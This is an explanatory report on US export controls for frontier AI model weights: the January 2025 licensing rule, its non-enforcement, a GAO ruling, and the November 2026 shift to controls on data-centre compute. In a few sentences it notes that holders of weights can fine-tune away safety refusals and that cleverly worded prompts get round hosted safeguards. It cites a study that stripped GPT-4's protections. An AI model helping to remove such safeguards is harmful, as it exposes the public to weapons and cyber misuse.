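# Controlling Frontier AI Model Weights as Dual-Use or Military Items

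## What model weights are and how export control works

Export control is a government's system for deciding which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, to whom and on what terms. States have long applied it to weapons and to civilian products that armies can also use. Some now apply it, or propose applying it, to the weights of the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them, the model's design and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The United States wrote a licensing rule for weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it issued a directive on two models from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and in October 2026 China drafted its own controls. Any government that takes this approach has to ask whether licensing can stop a computer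 file from spreading, and whether it would help build agreed rules for the military use of AI.

### What a copy of the weights allows

An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations, and its weights are the numbers that set how much each operation counts. The model computes y = f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as a question), y is the output, f is the arrangement of operations, called the architecture, and θ is the full set of weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. An algorithm feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After an enormous number of these steps, the output becomes useful, and everything the model has learned is stored in θ.

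The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, singled out the weights θ in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) because they are harder to reproduce than the rest of a model. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and outsiders can reverse-engineer much of what they keep back. Producing new weights requires a training run of several months or more on thousands of advanced chips. Without the weights, an adversary who has everything else has a program that returns gibberish. Yet θ is an ordinary file. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

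The *Background* chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, explains that outsiders who hold a model's weights can run it on their own or rented computers without sending any data to the developer. Hospitals and banks want this for confidentiality, and an army would want it for the same reason and for use in places with no internet connection. A large model in heavy use still needs something close to a commercial data centre, so a thief who had the weights but only a laptop could not run it at that scale.

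Holders of the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training briefly on new examples, and it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Developers normally train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a chemical weapon. Those refusals are stored in the weights, so a holder can train them away and pass on the altered copy. An army could also fine-tune a general model without the developer knowing, for example on its own intercepted radio traffic and the reports its analysts wrote from it, until the model could draft such reports itself.

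It is less clear how much this would add to a military's strength. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it expected foreign forces to use AI for planning, logistics and faster decisions, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. That forecast was about AI in general, and did not address what a fine-tuned copy of a commercial model would give an army beyond what it could build itself.

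Most customers never receive a copy of the weights and instead use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet, the developer's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. Users can still get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers offer fine-tuning through the API. NTIA cites a 2023 paper in which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to strip the protections from GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. A developer that notices such abuse can at least stop it. The bureau's January 2025 rule made the same distinction between access and copies, putting no new restriction on API access and regulating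 only where copies of the weights could go.

Developers keep the weights of closed-weight models and publish those of open-weight models for download. The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold the training data and code. Some developers give the weights only to vetted researchers. Publication is hard to undo. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which anyone could later remove the file.

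Regulators also need a way to identify the most capable models, and they have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold that recurs in the law is 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, 20,000 chips would reach that total in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The bureau treats training compute as a proxy for capability because, for a given architecture, more compute tends to produce a better model, but it acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

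### From the list to the licence

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, a company may export an item without a licence unless the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the official compilation of US rules, whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

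The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* describes the Commerce Control List, which classifies items into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each category has the same five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Its first digit gives the category, its letter gives the group, and the remaining digits indicate the reason for control and distinguish entries from one another. In January 2025, the bureau gave advanced closed weights the number 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

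The exporter next checks the destination. The bureau publishes a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence. The bureau gives the example of a hypothetical item worth $10,000 and bound for Chad, which is controlled for national-security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X only in the relevant national-security column, but one X is enough to require a licence. The exporter may still be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission for a defined class of transactions. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this list entry, so the exporter must find another exception or apply for a licence.

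Even where the chart does not require a licence, an exporter needs one to knowingly send an item to a barred user or for a barred use. US persons also need a licence to perform any contract or service that they know will support military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes China and Russia, even if the item involved falls outside the regulations. On its face, this rule already covers an American who knowingly provides AI services to Chinese military intelligence, whether or not model weights are on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also inform an exporter directly that a transaction needs a licence, and the exporter must then halt even a shipment already on its way.

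The bureau reviews licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It may start from a presumption of approval or denial, depending on the item and the destination. It can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as rules on how the recipient guards the item. Breaching a condition is itself a violation, and an exporter may no longer use a licence once the bureau gives notice that it has suspended or revoked it.

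### Dual-use items, munitions and foreign colleagues

The EAR deal mainly with dual-use items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730* defines as those with both civil applications and military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. Weapons come under a separate, stricter system. According to Stanford University's *Export Controls* guide, the State Department publishes the US Munitions List in its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list covers knowledge as well as hardware. For example, its firearms category in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, includes technical data and services directly related to the guns.

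The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts as exports both any shipment or transmission out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* includes conversation, as well as visual inspection that reveals the technology.

This matters to AI companies because they employ many foreign engineers. The bureau had classified weights as technology, so its January 2025 rule exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries. The munitions rules are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the dual-use rules, while every citizenship the person has ever held counts under the munitions rules. If an engineer was once an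 Iranian citizen and is now only a Canadian citizen, a conversation with them about controlled technology counts as an export to Canada under the dual-use rules and to both Canada and Iran under the munitions rules.

Other states run similar systems, and many work from common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War regime aimed at the East, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The Arrangement's *About Us* page describes two lists that members change only by consensus, a munitions list with 22 main entries and a list of dual-use goods and technologies. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes these decisions as politically binding. Each member applies the lists through its own law and decides whether to allow a sale. Every six months, members report to one another their arms transfers and some dual-use transfers and refusals.

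### Who may have a weapon, and how armies may use it

A military norm is an expectation that states share about arms or the use of force, whether or not a treaty records it. Most states follow the norm and demand a justification from any state that does not. There are two kinds of military norms, and they are easy to confuse when the subject is AI.

A non-proliferation norm concerns who may obtain a capability. For example, Wassenaar members have agreed on criteria for exporting shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can carry and fire at an airliner. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the criteria are non-binding. They amount to a shared understanding of which buyers should not have the missiles.

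A conduct norm governs how armed forces may use what they have. The 1980 UN protocol on incendiary weapons forbids attacks with air-dropped incendiaries on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, but it does not limit which states may buy or stockpile them. A government can acquire a weapon with all the required licences and then use it in a way most other states condemn.

An export licence is a non-proliferation tool because it governs transfers. It can include conditions on end use, but these bind the foreign recipient, not the exporting state's own forces. So a state could license frontier weights strictly, and persuade others to do the same, without any of them accepting limits on how their own militaries use AI.

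### Why weights look controllable, and why they do not

In several respects, weights suit export controls better than most software does. Only a handful of companies can afford a training run at the frontier, and NTIA cites a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training leading models was doubling about every ten months. These companies guard their weights closely for commercial reasons. Weights are also easy to identify because they are one set of numbers, without which the rest of the model is useless. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that an adversary who cannot get the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own, and the United States also controls those chips. Controls on chips and on weights would therefore reinforce each other.

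Model weights are hard to control because they can be copied. Unlike a shoulder-fired missile, which leaves the seller's stock when shipped and can be fired only once, weights stay with the seller after a sale, can be used indefinitely, and can be sent across the world quickly as a perfect copy. Licence conditions and revocations work only on a buyer who remains within reach of the law and whose copy has not reached anyone else. The bureau judged that after a single diversion it would be difficult to prevent further spread. Rising training costs ease this problem in some ways but also worsen it, because a thief saves more by stealing weights that cost more to train.

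The bureau also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, so it thought controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. A control on weights therefore has to be updated as the frontier advances, and at any moment it protects a lead of uncertain length over others.

In keeping with its general practice, the bureau required no licence for the weights of open-weight models. In January 2025 it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. Under that rule, a developer needed a licence to send its closed weights to a customer in Brazil but could post the same weights on the internet without one.

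## The January 2025 US rule on closed model weights

The weights control was a small part of a long rule that dealt mostly with AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the bureau, under the new administration, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control therefore has no track record, so any judgement of it has to start from the text.

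### Which weights the control covered

The new list entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" (the weights) of an AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", as quoted by the legal publisher JD Supra. A developer can calculate that total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve in practice (the utilisation), and the length of the training run.

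Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 35% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.86 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 33 days

The run uses about 79 million chip-hours, or roughly $159 million at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. A university or small company would not have reached the rule's threshold by accident.

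The entry did not cover published weights, however much computing had gone into training them, in line with a much older rule on public information. It also left out some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model was excluded if its training used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in an online archive of AI laws. A match was measured by an aggregate of widely used standard tests of AI models (benchmarks).

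Write C for the operations used to train a closed model, and P for the number needed to match the best published model. The entry then covered the closed model only if

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ P.

The rationale is that licensing a model's export does little good if the buyer can download a stronger one. P also rises as better open models appear, so the threshold could rise without the bureau writing a new rule. But the bureau did not control P, and the text did not restrict the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have lifted US controls on American models by publishing a strong enough one.

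### Four invented models

Suppose the best published model is model B in the table below, and matching it takes 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Above 10^26 and above what it takes to match B |
| B | Published | 2 × 10^26 | No | Its developer has published the weights |
| C | Closed | 4 × 10^25 | No | Below 10^26 |
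| D | Closed | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Above 10^26, but below what it takes to match B |

If the best open model before B was weaker than D, D's developer needed an export licence until B came out and none afterwards, though D itself had not changed. C's developer never needed a licence under 4E091, but the general bans on certain users and uses still applied to both C and D.

The result for D depends on how efficiently other people can train models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the exclusion as covering closed models that are less powerful than the most advanced open ones, even above 10^26 operations. The regulatory text instead compares numbers of operations. Suppose B's developer had found better methods and needed only 6 × 10^25 operations. D would then have used more operations than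 it takes to match B, so it would stay under control according to the regulatory text, even though B was stronger and free to download. Under the law firm's description, D would be excluded.

A developer in doubt could ask the bureau for an official classification. The provision for such requests refers to an "average" of widely used benchmarks, while the exclusion uses "aggregate". This small difference in wording could matter to a company whose model leads on coding tests but trails on others.

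*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions matter more than the threshold and make the rule largely symbolic. That seems right for a model like D, and in general if open models keep up with closed ones. It is less convincing for a model like A, whose developer could escape the control by publishing the weights but would be giving away an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. How much the control covered therefore depended on the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, which can change within months.

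### A licence for every destination

The bureau required a licence to export weights covered by 4E091 to any country, including Canada and Britain. It gave two reasons. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and the bureau thought the same tactic would do more damage with weights because they are so easy to copy. It also held that some risk of theft remains even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls.

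The bureau then exempted much of the allied world through a new standing permission, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was based on a list of 18 destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau said it had picked places whose governments act to prevent diversion and whose firms would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States. The list omitted Poland and Greece, both NATO members, as well as Israel, India and Singapore.

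Under AIA a developer could send controlled weights abroad without a licence if the recipient met these conditions:

- The recipient, and any ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed destination.
- The recipient's site was outside Macau and outside the countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
- The recipient stored the weights in a facility that met the bureau's security standards.

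The owner's nationality mattered more than the location. An American developer could put its weights in its own data centre in São Paulo, or in a French company's data centre there, if the site was secure enough. It could not use the exception to send them to a Brazilian company in São Paulo or to a Brazilian company's office in Paris.

For recipients with headquarters outside the listed destinations, the bureau would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. This was stricter than its treatment of chips. The same rule capped sales of advanced chips to most countries outside the list for 2025 to 2027, and the bureau presumed approval for sales up to that cap. An Indian company, for example, could expect approval to buy thousands of chips but denial of a licence for a single copy of the weights. The rule measured the cap in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's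 peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so the cap of 790 million per country equals about 49,000 such chips.

### Guarding the copies kept abroad

The bureau let weights leave the country because American developers may need to keep copies near their foreign customers to serve them well, and it considered the success of those developers a security interest in itself. It tried to make the copies hard to steal, and gave operators until January 2026 to meet the standards.

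Under the requirements in AGORA's copy, server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Nobody who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could have unescorted access. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

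Other requirements dealt with slow theft over a network. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. They also had to limit how much information could flow out through each interface that touched the weights, and monitor the flow. If the limit would let someone extract the full weights within six months, the operator could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

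That limit is strict. Sending the 200 gigabytes of a hundred-billion-weight model over six months (about 15.8 million seconds) takes just under 13 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 English words, per second. Any popular chatbot produces far more text than that, so in practice almost every commercial service would have had to run behind the narrow API. The bureau was evidently concerned about an intruder leaking the file in small pieces hidden in ordinary traffic.

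The same document ends by exempting intentional publication, so none of these provisions could stop a company from publishing its weights, data or code.

### Models trained abroad, or at home for foreign owners

A control on exports from the United States would not reach a model trained in another country. To cover such models, the bureau used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with US technology or equipment. It had applied such rules to chips for years, including chips made in Taiwan with American tools, and the January rule extended them to advanced chips going anywhere in the world.

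Under the new version for weights, if a developer abroad trained a model on chips that were subject to US law, and the model met the terms of 4E091, the weights were subject to US law too. The bureau did this by using the language of factories, treating the data centre as the "plant" and the chips as a major component of it.

A German company that trained a closed model above the threshold in Munich, on chips made in Taiwan, would need a US licence to sell a copy to a bank in Brazil, and it should expect a refusal. This would be true even if no American took part and nothing passed through the United States. The company could still send a copy to its own secure data centre in Brazil under licence exception AIA. Few foreign developers trained at that scale in January 2025, so the bureau was mostly asserting authority over future ones.

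The claim also covered foreign-produced weights that someone had trained further or modified, for example by fine-tuning or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to shrink the file. Otherwise, a foreign holder could have trained the weights for a few more hours and presented the result as a new product.

The rule let large data centres that the bureau had vetted in advance to receive chips, called validated end users, fine-tune a 4E091 model outside the listed destinations, but they needed permission to train one there. The fine-tuning could use no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. For model A, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the allowance is 1.25 × 10^26, which is more than the threshold for a whole new model. A percentage limit is a reasonable way to separate customising from rebuilding, but the allowance grows with the size of the model, so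 the most powerful models can be fine-tuned the most.

The remaining case was a foreign customer that trains a model inside the United States. Suppose an Indian group's American subsidiary rents 100,000 chips from a cloud provider in Virginia for 33 days to train a model. The weights are created in Virginia, so nothing has been exported yet. If the subsidiary then copies them to its parent's servers in Mumbai, it exports controlled weights.

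The bureau responded with a warning rather than a ban. Its guidance to exporters includes a numbered list of "red flags", facts that should make a company ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied when a cloud provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

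This duty is fairly light because it relies on the customer to answer honestly. It also depends on the provider seeing the whole training run. A customer could train a model halfway with one provider and finish it with another, and neither provider would have sold 10^26 operations. The rule was firmer for companies in the listed destinations that bought advanced chips under AIA. They had to certify that they would not, without the bureau's permission, rent the chips out to train 4E091 models for companies from outside those destinations.

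### The bureau's reasons

The case for the rule rested largely on assessments by other parts of the government. In February 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, assessed that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist mass surveillance. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security reached a similar view on weapons of mass destruction, and applied it to both states and non-state groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting so that people without training could make such weapons cheaply.

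These are forecasts about what models might do as they improve, and they support a control on weights to different degrees. A foreign army has an obvious use for its own copy, which would keep its data private. The argument about amateurs and chemical weapons is less direct. The rule left API access alone, and an amateur who wants instructions does not need a 200-gigabyte file and a rack of servers if a website will answer the question. The bureau has to assume that developers can refuse and monitor such requests on their own servers, and that someone with a stolen copy would strip out the refusals and offer the model to others. That is plausible, but it makes this argument depend on how good the developer's safeguards are. The cyber argument falls in between, because both a state's hackers and a criminal group could run a stolen copy at scale.

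The bureau also argued that keeping the newest weights in secure places would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safety measures before the weights spread around the world. On this view, a control that delays the spread by a year succeeds even if it cannot prevent it.

Every entry on the control list has a stated ground, and the bureau put weights under regional stability, which it was already using for advanced chips. It probably chose this ground largely because doing so made a broad licence exception unavailable. When national security is the only ground of control, an existing exception lets exporters ship goods to a large group of friendly countries without a licence. In the part of the rule on chips, the bureau pointed out that a worldwide requirement imposed "for other than national security reasons" rules this exception out. The regulations have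 a similar exception for technology, the category in which the bureau had placed weights. Controlling weights for regional stability made that exception unavailable too, so exporters would have to rely on narrower permissions such as AIA, with its conditions on ownership and storage.

The rule's purpose was still military. The bureau cited its governing statute, which directs it to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US national security. Under the rule's conditions on use, validated data centres had to keep controlled items away from the armed forces and intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries, and from any others that the bureau named. No condition dealt with how American or allied forces might use the same models, so in the terms set out earlier the rule was a non-proliferation measure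 rather than a conduct measure.

### Training compute as a measure of military capability

The bureau had reasonable grounds for using training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. It attributed progress in AI partly to huge increases in computing power and data, and noted that leading developers were scaling up several-fold each year. A compute threshold is also easy to administer. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before a training run begins, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer has rented, but can't tell how good the customer's model is at finding software flaws, so red flag 28 would be unworkable with a threshold based on capability. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had already used the 10^26 figure for a reporting duty, and China's October 2026 draft uses it again.

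A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly, though, as the bureau's own figures for chips show. The bureau capped the computing power that a validated company could install in a given country outside the listed destinations. It aimed to keep the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The cap was 633 million in total processing performance for the first quarter of 2025 and 5,064 million for 2027, or about 40,000 and 317,000 of the chips in the example above. At 35% utilisation, the smaller cluster would need about 84 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The larger one would need about 10 days, even though the bureau meant it to be a year behind the frontier. The exclusion tied to open models would correct for this only if open models improved at the same pace.

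Gains in efficiency cause the opposite problem. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today is controlled, but a year later a newcomer can build its equal with 8 × 10^25 and export it freely. There was already an example when the bureau issued its rule. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a model called V3 and put its final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5% of the threshold. DeepSeek's own tests placed V3 close to the leading closed models of the time. The figure left out earlier experiments, and developers choose which tests to report, but even a generous correction leaves V3 well below the threshold.

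The threshold also does not count computing power that a user spends after training. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers and does better when it has more time. A user can get a similar effect by running a model many times and keeping the best result. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The method works only when the user can recognise a correct answer, which is often possible in hacking because an attacker can run the code and see whether it breaks in. A model below the threshold, with enough chips to run it many times, may therefore be more useful to a military hacking unit than a stronger model that gets one attempt. US controls on chips limit this to some extent, since the extra attempts need hardware.

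Training compute is a weaker guide to military value than to general ability. A system that sorts radar signals or guides a drone can be very useful to an army and need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The same problem applies to the bureau's own example, a model trained on biological sequences. Biden's 2023 order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on such data, but 4E091 used only 10^26. The threshold is of little use for specialised models, but it is a reasonable proxy for general-purpose ones, where nobody can list the military uses in advance and size is a rough guide to how many there will be.

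The benchmarks behind the floating exclusion share this weakness because they measure general ability. Model D, the closed model that an open rival overtook, might be mediocre at most things but far better than the rival at breaking into computer networks. An aggregate of widely used tests could easily miss that, and D's developer could then have exported the weights without a licence under 4E091.

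## How the US weights control was dropped

The Commerce Department dropped the weights control in two steps. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the January rule, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026. The licence requirement for weights remained law for the eighteen months in between.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

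The May announcement was a press release. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. With the release, the bureau issued three guidance documents, none of them mainly about weights. They covered chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to barred buyers, and China's own advanced chips.

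A US agency normally has to conduct a formal rulemaking to repeal a rule, and the department had not done so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the web version of the release "announced" a rescission while the PDF "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the January text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In April 2026 the online code still contained red flag 28, which warns cloud providers about customers who train controlled models.

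The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A developer that sent closed weights to a Brazilian customer without a licence could expect no penalty, but it was breaking a rule that a later administration might have enforced.

The pause also caused confusion about an older chip rule. Since November 2023 the bureau had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. The January 2025 rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed too. The bureau did not confirm that the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig.

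The department had promised a replacement. On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). In its published agenda, the bureau said the new rule would rescind "portions" of the January rule and create a more streamlined system for deploying American AI abroad, but it did not specify whether the weights control would survive. On 13 March the office announced that the bureau had withdrawn the draft (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

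### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule.

On 12 May 2026 GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule. The Act covers agency statements that apply generally, have future effect and carry out policy. The release met this definition because in it the department told everyone subject to the January rule that it would no longer apply that rule.

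The department objected that the release merely opened a rulemaking. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal, which it held was not yet final. The department also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO rejected this because the order to staff was already complete, with no draft or comment period to follow.

The Act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. The Commerce Department compared its policy to a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings, which GAO had found exempt on that ground in 2018. GAO replied that the memo had changed only how prosecutors spent their time and left everyone's legal duties as they were, whereas the Commerce Department had set aside a whole set of duties, including the licence requirement for weights. The department had also told GAO that non-enforcement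 would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to call the policy an internal matter.

Under GAO's reasoning, the policy could not lawfully take effect until the department submitted it to Congress. The decision, printed in the Senate record on 18 May (congress.wiki, 2026), did not force the department to start issuing licences. The November rule made the dispute largely moot by repealing the text that the department had declined to enforce.

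### Objections to the rule and to the weights control

Most of the public argument was about chips. In its press release, the department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and predicted severe harm to industry. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, the department also complained that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from both industry and US allies.

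Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed the rule as soon as it appeared, and two European commissioners objected to limits on chip sales to some EU members. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the caps on chip sales but keep the security standards for data centres. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule but reduce the number of chips that second-tier countries could buy without a licence.

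The bureau had answered some of this in advance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, in January 2025 it presented the system as a way to give countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the strongest models and large clusters of chips. This answer is reasonable for chips, because a data centre in India could qualify by meeting the bureau's standards, but weaker for weights, because the rule set a presumption of denial outside the listed destinations.

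The weights control itself drew different complaints. *The Open Weight Paradox* argued that developers could escape it by publishing their weights, and critics also said its fixed threshold would become outdated. The bureau's best defence was that even a delay would be useful. Nobody could test either view, because the control never operated.

The department did not rely on these complaints. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, it notes that it never enforced the January rule and gives no separate reason for ending the control on weights. The weights control seems to have been dropped because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips, so its repeal is poor evidence that licensing weights cannot work.

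### What the November 2026 rule changed

The bureau announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into force four days later. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. "Super Intelligence", in the press release's title, is the term a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".

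National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the bureau removed:

- the 4E091 entry for weights, and the foreign direct product rule that extended it to models trained abroad;
- License Exception AIA, which had let developers send weights to companies from 18 favoured destinations;
- the ranking of countries, and the special authorisation for data centres.

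The bureau kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, its general programme for vetted end users and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. A German company that trains a model on chips subject to US law can sell a copy of the weights to a Brazilian bank without a licence under 4E091, but US law still applies to the chips.

The main new control concerns chips in data centres outside the United States. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau's text of the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the January 2025 rule used for its caps on chips. A company is from one of those places if it or its ultimate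 parent is headquartered there.

An Nvidia H100 chip scores 15,832, so 758 chips exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The January 2025 rule had let a single customer buy more than twice that computing power each year without a licence. The bureau combines the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

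Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to explain how it screens its clients, the bureau presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The duty continues after the sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local firms and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau decides applications case by case and exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content.

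The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The table compares the new rule with the January 2025 rule, had the bureau enforced it.

| Transaction | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
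|---|---|---|
| A US developer sends closed weights covered by 4E091 to a Brazilian company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence under 4E091 |
| A supplier sends one H100 to the same company in Brazil | No licence for small orders | Licence, decided case by case |
| A Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Red flag if the customer is training a 4E091 model | Licence, decided case by case |
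| A data centre in Virginia rents the same chips to the same company | Red flag if the customer is training a 4E091 model | Outside the new data-centre control |

Under the January 2025 rule, a Brazilian company would have found chips much easier to get than weights, but weights are now easier to get. General bans on certain users and uses still apply to every row of the table.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (1 December 2026) mentions no amendment to the rule. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

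### Controlling compute in place of weights

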